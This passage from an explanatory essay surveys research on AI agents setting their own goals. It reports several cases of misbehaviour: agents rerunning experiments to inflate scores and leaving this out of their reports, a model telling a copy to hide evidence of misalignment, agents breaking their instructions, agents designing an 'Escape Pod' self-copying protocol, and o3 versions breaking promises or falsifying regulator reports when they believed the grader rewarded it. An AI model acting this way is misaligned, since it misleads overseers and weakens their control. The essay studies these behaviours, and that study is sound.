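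Some of the agents' choices were good. Du and Chung ran Station on two questions with no original paper to compare against. One concerned subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another through unrelated data such as lists of numbers. Station's agents found that the trait passes on best when the second model's trainable add-on is neither very small nor very large. Human researchers had published the same result too recently for the agents to have learned it in training. The agents also repaired a failed transfer by training only the model's early layers, which Du and Chung believe is a new discovery. But people searched the agents' output by hand for results worth reporting, so humans made some of the choices here too.

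### Two papers that the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) got a much less flattering result. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, another leading conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to produce its own paper. One of the researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's version on a scale from 1 to 6. The agent's papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

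The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

The agents went wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other was trying to detect when new data no longer resembles a model's training data. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours after small tests, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Its human reviewer called the conclusion "a huge leap".

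Both agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer, which the team had built into the system, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of trying something else, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

The agents also lost track of their instructions. Kirgis and colleagues had told them how long to explore and how long the papers could be, and they broke both rules. This is also a problem for the structural argument. POET always applied its rule for admitting new courses because the rule was part of its program, but a rule that is only written in an agent's instructions constrains the agent much less.

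Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. To check whether the software around the model had caused the mistakes, the team gave the question about detecting changed data to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. It made many of the same mistakes, although it managed its money differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

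Station's results suggest that the arrangement of the agents matters more than this check implies, because two of its six researchers ran on the same Claude model. But the tests used different standards. A Station report could earn credit for recovering eight of eleven findings even if the rest was dull, while a conference reviewer has to judge whether the whole paper is worth publishing.

### A training method that two models failed to invent

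In a third test, which had a clear numerical target, Epoch AI asked agents to invent a better way of training language models (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen this method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

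Neither Sol nor Fable 5 invented anything comparable to the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower and violated the spirit of the task in places. After correcting for both problems, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

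Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points even if the method does nothing. The models' notes show that they understood this. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report left them out.

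Epoch AI had fixed the goal, the environment and the available actions, and the agents still did something nobody wanted. That counts against the idea that fixing these things determines behaviour. But the limits arguably worked, because the damage went no further than two misleading reports, which people caught by checking. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied behaved more honestly, and gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason is that they had no single number to maximise.

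The test also doesn't clearly separate solving a problem from choosing what to try. The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the human method. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding that method, while Fable 5.1 tried it but gave up after some bad results. Neither fully matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch AI gave it the paper. So these agents had trouble both finding a good idea and making one work.

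### How quickly the limits are moving

Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. OpenAI's figures on its own research point the same way. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help:

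| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The table would understate the improvement if those tasks are now harder, and overstate it if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit agents. Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

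These mostly measure problem-solving, because researchers decide which tasks to hand over. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company aims to build a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

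An agent's surroundings can also limit it. AdA plateaued after about a month of training, which sceptics can reasonably take as a sign that nobody has yet built a system that keeps discovering things indefinitely. The plateau also shows that a huge number of task variants doesn't guarantee as many new things to learn, much as OMNI's robot could arrange silverware in endless ways without learning anything worthwhile. But we can't infer much from a plateau in one simulated world about an agent that can work on real chemistry or real markets, which are far less likely to run out of new things in a month.

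### Capable AI in a slow world

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider the limits of agents together with the limits of the world around them. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies.

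Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that too few people take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously. They place people's views on a chart with one axis for each. Many heads of AI companies share a corner with some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The opposite corner belongs to people who want to protect existing institutions from AI.

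On agents, they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. Their main evidence is the pair of rejected papers. All three researchers also worked on that study, so it doesn't independently confirm their view. Epoch AI's result and the low ratings of Station's proposals do fit that view fairly well.

Kapoor and colleagues would like to loosen their favourite examples of bottlenecks. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years, and they want to know how to make trials faster. That is sensible for medicine, but removing a bottleneck also removes an obstacle to harmful plans, which is a problem for anyone who relies on bottlenecks for safety. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that safety should come from a wide range of defences, above all from making society more resilient, and not from delay alone. This is a good answer if the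 defences are ready before the bottlenecks are removed.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also leaves room for its view of agents to be wrong. It describes plans to repeat the tests regularly to find out how quickly better training could overcome the agents' lack of creativity and judgement. Even if it does, a shortage of computing power or of data from real experiments might slow progress.

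### Why poor taste doesn't make an agent harmless

The simplest reply to the argument from ability is that agents don't need to choose goals well if people choose for them. AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis without having to work out that the question mattered. A company can combine its researchers' taste in problems with its agents' skill at solving them, and get a great deal of science and technology out of agents that could never have chosen what to work on. But the people choose only the overall goal, and an agent working for months still has to set hundreds of smaller goals along the way.

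Agents may also learn to choose. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later found. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could use its verdicts as a reward in training. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but point out that both papers the AI reviewed were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

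Poor taste in goals becomes more dangerous, though, if agents get better at achieving goals faster than they get better at choosing them. Suppose an agent sets itself 100 goals, of which 10 are worthwhile, and achieves half of each kind. That gives 5 worthwhile successes and 45 pointless ones. If it learns to achieve every goal but chooses no better, the totals become 10 and 90. If one in ten of the pointless successes does some damage, the number of damaging successes doubles from 4.5 to 9, even though a sceptic could still say that an agent with only 10 worthwhile successes isn't much of a scientist.

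Doing harm also takes less judgement than making a discovery. A compound can be poisonous without being scientifically interesting, and an agent can mislead people without having an original idea. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the way to a human invention, yet OpenAI reported incidents from its internal use of the model that included attempts to tell another copy to hide evidence of misalignment. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, discusses these incidents and was somewhat reassured that the behaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had shared it. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Neither worry depends on how well the model picks research topics.

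The evidence on how agents choose goals comes almost entirely from science, where value is hard to measure and the streetlight effect leads agents astray, towards whatever is easy to measure. Much more can be measured in industry, including profit, output and market share, as well as the money and computing power that agents would want if the convergence argument is right. An agent that drifts towards measurable goals might therefore run a business quite well, even though it would make a mediocre scientist.

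## What happens in experiments when agents are left to find goals

People chose the main question that Station and its rivals researched, but in a few experiments since 2025 they have left even that open. In some, software writes an agent's goals, and in others, researchers start a language-model agent without giving it a task. Most of these experiments are small, but they let us compare the arguments on both sides with what agents have done.

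### Goals that compete to survive

Habitats, a Google DeepMind system that writes goals as Python programs, is one of the clearest attempts to discover goals automatically. It keeps a population of pairs, each with a reward program and the policy trained on it. In every generation, Habitats trains a policy from scratch on each new reward, then scores every policy under every reward in the population. A pair survives only if its policy gets the highest score on its own reward and beats an agent that moves at random.

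Suppose the agent is a simulated animal, and three rewards pay for running, crawling and leaping:

| | Reward A (running) | Reward B (crawling) | Reward C (leaping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Policy B | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Policy C | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Random movement | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pair A is eliminated because its policy earns 10 for running, the goal it trained for, while policy C, which trained for leaping, earns 12 for running. Pairs B and C survive because nothing scores higher than their policies on their own rewards. Eliminating pair A removes its reward as well as its policy, so the population loses running as a goal even though policy C is good at it. If random movement had earned 6 for leaping, pair C would have been eliminated too.

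Bolouri and colleagues use the same table to measure the population's diversity. They rescale each column so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Policy A's row is then (0.75, 0, 0), policy B's is (0, 1, 0) and policy C's is (1, 0.17, 1). The distance between two policies is 0 if they have the same pattern of strengths and 1 if they have no strengths in common. A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 0.88 apart, and A and C are 0.30 apart. The population's diversity is the average of these distances, 0.73.

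A language model called the Planner then reads the whole table, the reward programs, the diversity score and a score for how well the policies do on their own rewards. It decides how many new rewards to add. For each one, it picks zero to three surviving parents and writes a short instruction in English. A second model, the Mutator, turns the instruction into code, with up to three retries if the code fails a syntax check or a trial run. The survivors and the new pairs make up the next generation, and the surviving policies don't train any further.

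The designers wrote the survival rule in code but put some of their preferences in the prompts. They instruct the Planner to try radical changes when the policies are doing well but behave too much alike, and the Mutator to produce simple rewards that bring out "interesting and diverse behaviors". Neither the survival rule nor these instructions include a check for whether a behaviour would be harmful.

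### What the Habitats runs produced

Bolouri and colleagues ran Habitats three times in each of four simulated environments. In one, the agent moves cards between a deck, its hand and three places on a table. The other three are standard movement tests: a pole on a moving cart, a one-legged hopper, and a simplified cheetah with one front leg and one back leg. The researchers discarded the tasks that normally come with these three, so the policies learned only from rewards that the language models wrote.

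The experiments compared Habitats with two simpler systems that use the same survival rule. Direct Mutation has no Planner, and its Mutator just produces variations on the survivors. Independent Generation writes every new reward without information about the survivors. Averaged over the four environments, final diversity was 0.38 for Habitats, 0.22 for Direct Mutation and 0.16 for Independent Generation.

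Habitats came first in every environment, but with only three runs, chance could have affected the results a lot. In the card environment, Habitats scored 0.67 (standard deviation 0.20) and Direct Mutation scored 0.39 (standard deviation 0.27). The scores aren't fully comparable, because each system's diversity depends on the rewards it wrote.

The researchers compared all three systems on ten new card tasks. They froze 15 policies from each system's final population and trained a controller to switch between them. They then compared each controller with an ordinary policy that had trained from scratch on the task for 20,000 episodes, counting ties as half a win. After 10,000 episodes of training, the controller for the Habitats policies had a win rate of 62%, compared with 53% for Direct Mutation and 47% for Independent Generation.

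So the policies learned something reusable, though the Planner's contribution looks modest. The lead over Direct Mutation is less than one task in ten, and after 5,000 episodes Direct Mutation was slightly ahead, 48% to 47%. The comparison also leaves out the training needed to build the library: each of the 15 policies had already trained for up to 20,000 episodes. Although the language models were never shown the ten tasks, some of the tasks closely resemble goals that Habitats had found itself, such as putting cards in ascending order.

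One cheetah learned to run backwards after the Planner asked for a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop". Bolouri and colleagues illustrate this example, but it is weaker evidence of invention than it looks, because the prompt describing the cheetah lists running backwards as a possible goal. The cart and pole is a better example. People normally use this environment to teach balancing, so a pole that hangs straight down counts as a failure. Habitats wrote a reward for keeping the pole down while the cart moved at a steady speed, and the prompt contains no similar example.

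The card runs also show how one goal can affect others. In one run, a policy trained on a reward called The Composite Arithmetic Solver outperformed several specialists on their own rewards. It replaced four of them, including the specialists in sorted and consecutive cards, and the population temporarily became less varied. Variety returned when later generations added goals involving prime numbers, even numbers and divisibility. Another run had no such loss of variety. Even someone who had read every reward program in the first run would have struggled to predict the takeover, because it depended on what the policies had learned.

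Changing the language model had a large but uneven effect. In the card environment, final diversity was 0.49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.38 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon. The difference between the two Flash models could be chance, but the gap between them and Argon is much larger than the variation between runs. The survival rule and prompts were the same each time, so designers who had studied only those would have missed a good part of what determined the goals.

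### The policies in Habitats never choose their goals

Habitats shows that software can find goals nobody specified and train agents to reach them. The Planner and Mutator, not the policies, write the rewards for these goals. Their weights stay fixed, and they learn from the results only through the text in their prompts. The cheetah's policy only controls its joints and can't read or change its reward program.

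The experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent would resist having its goal changed. In Habitats, a separate program removes pairs from the population, and the policy has no action that could stop this. The environments, available actions and training methods also stay the same, so a cheetah could not gather computing power to help it run backwards, even if its policy were capable of planning to.

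Bolouri and colleagues didn't measure harm either. Their responsible-use statement warns that outside controlled simulations, automatic goal-writing could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in evaluation or weaken human oversight. For real-world use, they call for restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to stop the system and undo its changes. These precautions are sensible, but the experiments don't test them or the dangers. It also isn't clear what would count as an unintended goal in Habitats, since the designers asked for anything simple and interesting.

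### A model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the same language model to invent programming puzzles as goals and to solve them. Training on both tasks updated the model's weights.

Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so an input of 3 gives 7. The model might have to predict the 7 from the program and the 3, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short hint. A computer runs the code and checks the answer, so people don't have to supply questions or solutions.

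To decide how much to reward a new puzzle, the system has the model attempt it several times. A puzzle that the model always or never solves earns its inventor nothing. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed. With eight attempts, the number that Zhao and colleagues used, the rewards look like this:

| Successful attempts out of 8 | Reward for inventing the puzzle |
|---|---|
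| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say that puzzles of moderate difficulty get the highest reward, but their formula gives the most to puzzles that the model solves only rarely. This pushes the model to invent puzzles that it usually fails to solve.

One version started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter model that specialises in code. Training raised its average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, and on coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Its combined score was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, even though the other models had trained on problems that people had collected. The starting model's initial training, on ordinary data, had included a great deal of human work.

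Learning to choose better puzzles accounted for only a small part of the improvement. In a test on the general-purpose version of the model, Zhao and colleagues let it keep inventing puzzles but trained it only on solving them. Its combined score still rose from 39.8 to 45.4, about four-fifths of the gain from the full method, which reached 46.8. The model chose the content of its puzzles, but the designers had fixed the three kinds of puzzle, the scoring and the instructions, and these seem to have produced most of the improvement.

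The researchers also flagged an "uh-oh moment" at step 132 of training, when a version built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B generated a plan for a "ludicrous and convoluted" function that would be hard to predict. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers saw several worrying passages from this model and concluded that such systems still need oversight.

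Much of this passage has an ordinary explanation. The model was prompted to write a difficult puzzle, called an "I.Q. test", for a "test subject". The reward also favours puzzles that the solver usually fails, so the task was more or less to outsmart someone. The remark about less intelligent humans goes beyond the prompt, but a model that has read a lot of human writing about clever machines could easily produce it. After writing the passage, the model only proposed another puzzle.

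It is also hard to tell how common such passages were. Zhao and colleagues print one example without giving a rate, and the training settings imply 384 responses per step, or about 50,000 by step 132. The passage shows that this kind of language can appear when a model sets its own tasks, but not that the model had adopted outsmarting people as a final goal, and the researchers don't claim that it had.

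### Agents told to do what they want

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) used a prompt that told each agent it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent's only tools let it store notes and send messages to a human operator. Whenever the agent finished a response, the system started it again with its earlier messages and thoughts. Szeider ran each of six models three times, for a total of 18 runs of ten cycles each.

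In seven runs, the agents started projects. One, running on OpenAI's o3, read up on ant colonies and designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave a warning scent as well as an attractive one. It wrote code to test the idea but couldn't run it, so it worked through the code step by step and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and planned a better experiment. In the remaining seven runs, the agents mostly wrote philosophy about their own nature.

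The choice depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, between 0 and 0.2. At settings that low, runs from the same prompt can be nearly identical, so the consistent results are weaker evidence of a model's tendencies than they would be at a higher temperature.

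Szeider thinks the agents' training on human text is the most plausible explanation for these patterns. The prompt probably mattered too, since it described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. The operator also influenced some runs by answering questions. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

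No agent asked for greater abilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep running after the session ended. This is mildly reassuring, because the agents could have asked the operator for more tools. But they could only take notes and send messages, so they had few other ways to seek power.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave their agent somewhat more freedom. It could run code and read, write and list files, and it had to set itself a task whenever the user didn't provide one. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters. The researchers describe its behaviour but don't report how many runs they made or how often each behaviour occurred.

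When left to choose its own tasks, the model wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, and programs to check for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes. It solved these tasks very well but struggled to choose what to do next. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data, and that the model had probably never been trained to choose tasks.

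Small changes to the setup strongly affected what the agent did. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often kept rereading the same ones. If it failed to record a finished task, it set itself the same task again in the next run. Asking it to record each task with the action and the outcome produced the most variety. When a user asked for something more original, the agent complied in the next run but didn't save the request, so the effect soon wore off.

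The agent's working folder contained its own source code. The agent could find the file that contained its prompt, and it once read the code to work out what the user would ask next, but it didn't seem to realise that the code was its own. An agent can hardly set out to protect its own program if it doesn't know which program that is, so we can't conclude from the study whether a more capable agent would try.

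### What happens when there is useful work to do

An empty folder may simply give an agent nothing worth doing. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, tested this by giving agents files resembling those of a real public service. The four sets of files covered a city budget, hospital staffing, a college course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each contained problems that an attentive employee might fix, such as gaps in the records or reviews waiting for a decision.

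The experiment covered ten models, many of them small or old by the standards of late 2026, and included 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. In 1,800 runs, the prompt left the choice of work open, with wording such as "Do what you want." In the other 600, the task was to write a short summary of the files.

| | Open prompt | Summary task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent read the main records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
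| Runs in which it produced something or set itself a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

When given an open prompt, the agents nearly always read the files but usually did nothing with them. About 80% of these runs reached the turn or time limit without the agent writing a file. This hardly changed when the files included useful records. In an earlier experiment with the same models and an almost empty folder, agents produced something or set themselves a task in 16.0% of runs.

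Some of this passivity comes from the test itself. In 32% of the open runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask a person for one. Only the agent changed the files, so it had no new messages or deadlines to respond to.

Results also varied widely between models. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything under the open prompts, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of runs, mostly empty or generic files. Claude Sonnet 4 most often wrote something that agreed with the records, but contradicted them in 13% of its runs.

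Kozachek and Srivastava later ran another 600 tests with the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," replacing Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer available, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new model worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of its runs, while the other nine models did so in 3% of theirs. In 35% of its runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. One model can't establish a trend, but this result is a good reason not to assume that stronger agents will be as passive as the other nine. It also fits the worry that agents can become more active before they become reliable.

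Agents rarely tested the limits of the system, doing so in 0.7% of all turns. In most of these turns, they reasoned about Python modules that the sandbox had blocked, and they seldom tried to escape. Agents averaged 0.87 such turns per run in the almost empty folder, compared with 0.34 with the public-service files. Kozachek and Srivastava warn that an agent that behaves well when it has plenty to read may behave differently when it doesn't.

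### Six agents on the open internet

The longest of these experiments, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents were built on OpenClaw and used models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Gemma families. They had no assigned task, but each had a budget that shrank whenever it used its language model, and running out counted as death. They could rewrite the files describing their identity and policies, and change how often they woke up.

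Each agent started with $600. The agents wrote essays, composed more than a thousand pieces of music, built websites and talked to one another. On about day 85, one sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5. No agent earned enough to support itself, and from 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day.

OpenClaw's standard prompt had included the sentence "You have no independent goals" and an instruction not to seek self-preservation, replication, resources or power. In late April the researchers removed both, along with the instruction to stay silent when idle. They also began describing the agents as artificial life. Activity that the agents started themselves then rose steeply.

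Masumori and colleagues are cautious about this result because they made several changes at about the same time and had no comparison group. Their measure is also loose, since it counted a Discord message as spontaneous if nobody had posted in the previous 15 minutes, which could include a slow reply. Still, the prompt probably made a real difference. This suggests that a few sentences can suppress much self-directed behaviour, and that whoever runs the agent can easily remove those sentences.

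Some of what the agents built concerned their own survival. They designed an "Escape Pod" protocol that would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the group agreed that its host machine had died. But the researchers had organised the agents around staying alive and had made death a constant possibility, so survival was close to being their assigned goal. The experiment therefore can't show that agents with other goals would also come to want survival, as instrumental convergence would imply.

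The researchers saw no harmful escalation, no seizure of resources and no attempt to get around containment. People monitored the agents throughout and could stop any of them. In the most worrying incident they describe, an outsider sent one agent an unsolicited email containing an access key, and the agent used the key in a command before checking who had sent it.

Masumori and colleagues also found that language models good at solving an assigned problem were much worse at finding problems whose solution would help them survive. They suggest adding a separate layer that sets goals and passes concrete tasks to the model. If that works, it would remove one of the limits that sceptics rely on.

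Other developers leave agents unsupervised under tighter rules. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began automatically after a user had been away for half an hour. The agent picked its own tasks from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement. Its policy allowed it to write reports, build tools and do reversible maintenance, but not to publish, make payments or make destructive changes. The session shows that an agent can choose its own work without broad permission to act, though one session isn't enough to establish how well such limits hold.

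### How much a small experiment can rule out

If a dangerous behaviour never appears in an experiment, it may still be fairly common. Suppose it happens with probability p in each run, independently of the others. The chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit on how common the behaviour could be:

| Runs without the behaviour | Upper limit on its true rate |
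|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Szeider's 18 runs are therefore compatible with agents asking for greater abilities as often as about one time in seven. For any single model, with three runs, the rate could be more than half. Even these limits are too low, because they assume that runs are independent, and low-temperature runs of the same model are not. The six agents in OpenLife read each other's messages and learned from each other's mistakes, so in some ways they amount to one long run.

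If people started a million agents a day, an incident rate of 0.01% would mean 100 incidents a day. At that rate, an experiment would need about 30,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

More runs can't reveal a behaviour that the setup makes impossible. Repeating the cheetah experiment a million times, for example, wouldn't show whether agents try to prevent their own replacement. To find out, researchers have to give an agent the means to do so in a place where it can't do real damage.

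The results depend on the setup as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both Szeider's study and the public-service tests. Szeider's system restarted the agent whenever it finished, and the model wrote tens of thousands of characters per run about itself and its experiments. The public-service system let the agent end the run, and the model often read each file once, wrote at most one summary and stopped. It would be a mistake to treat either result as the model's real preference.

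Training data probably explains many of the goals in these studies, from prime-number checkers to philosophy. That is a reason to be cautious about an agent's description of its own motives, but it gives little reason to think the agents are safe. An agent that copied a power-hungry machine from a novel would do the same damage as one that had worked out a reason to seek power. If goals come from training data, they could also change with the next model, as the diversity of goals did in Habitats.

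When an experiment gives an agent no task and lets it do whatever it wants, the agent can't disobey, so it is hard to tell an aim that nobody intended from a harmless use of its freedom. The difference is easier to see when researchers assign a task and the agent pursues something else.

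## Whether trained agents acquire aims nobody gave them

Reinforcement learning has produced mismatches like this in simple games for years. The agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is the best-known case of *goal misgeneralisation*, which Langosco and colleagues described in 2022. An agent misgeneralises its goal when it still acts competently in a new situation but pursues something its designers didn't intend. The coin agent played well but ran to the wrong place, whereas an agent that kept falling into pits on a new level would just be bad at the game.

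Agents can develop new behaviour without acquiring a new aim. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could use them. The researchers hadn't rewarded the agents for using tools, but each trick served the goal they had set, so the agents had at most acquired new instrumental subgoals.

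### Old goals can leave traces

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found evidence that a goal can still affect an agent's behaviour after the agent has trained on a new one. Brown and Young trained simple agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents trained on one object for three million steps, and others went on to train on a second object for another three million. Brown and Young then put each of the 108 agents in mazes that contained two objects, often ones it had never been trained to find, and recorded which it reached first.

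Training had never required the agents to choose between two objects, so they might have chosen erratically. Instead, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice as

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

When two objects have equal scores, the agent chooses each half the time. When object A's score is two points higher, the agent chooses A 88% of the time. When Brown and Young fitted the scores to some pairs of objects and tested them on others, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of cases.

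Agents trained on one object and then another kept some attraction to features of the first, even when the second didn't share them. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then on a black ring would tend to keep some preference for red things and for crosses. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

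An agent's past practice goals might therefore shape what it does in unfamiliar situations, even if its current instructions don't mention them. The effect could be weaker in agents like the CURIOUS robot arm, which receives a description of its current goal, whereas Brown and Young's agents had only a picture of the maze. A leftover preference for crosses is also much simpler than a plan.

### Testing whether a model works for its grader

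Researchers could expose the coin-collecting agent's mistake by moving the coin. Exposing such a mistake in a language model is harder. During training, an automated *grader* scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to do what they want behaves exactly like a model that tries to get high scores from the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper measures this by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

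Stating the grader's preference in a prompt doesn't work well, because the model may recognise a test. GPT-5.5 recognised one and wrote the code it thought the testers wanted. Højmark and colleagues instead trained each model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe what the grader prefers and what someone else prefers, but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so they give the model no example to copy.

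Researchers make two copies of the model with opposite beliefs. One learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies learn that the grader and users disagree, because a model that learned only that the grader liked double quotes might use them because it assumed that users liked them too.

If R₁ is the share of answers with double quotes when the grader supposedly prefers them, and R₂ is the share when users supposedly do, the measure is

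gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues first tried this on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. The main exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

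They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training run that was meant to increase the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its supposed preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the conflict was between two of those other parties, so the models had become more sensitive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general.

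Højmark and colleagues also tested something more important than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader wants the task done and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
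|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Anyone who tested the late version only while it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. That result would have been little help in predicting how it would behave if its belief about the grader changed.

### How far the o3 result reaches

The same pattern appeared in a second honesty test, in which the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying reports to a regulator. The model's beliefs about the grader made little difference to the early version but a large difference to the late one.

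Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In the modified version of gpt-oss-120b, changing the model's belief about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents didn't mention the cheating methods, so the models had apparently learned something broader than one method of cheating.

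Other companies' models show some evidence of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. But a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

The evidence for an increase during training comes from only one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was smaller and less certain. The released o3 might behave differently, because the tested versions had no safety training. Training on false documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

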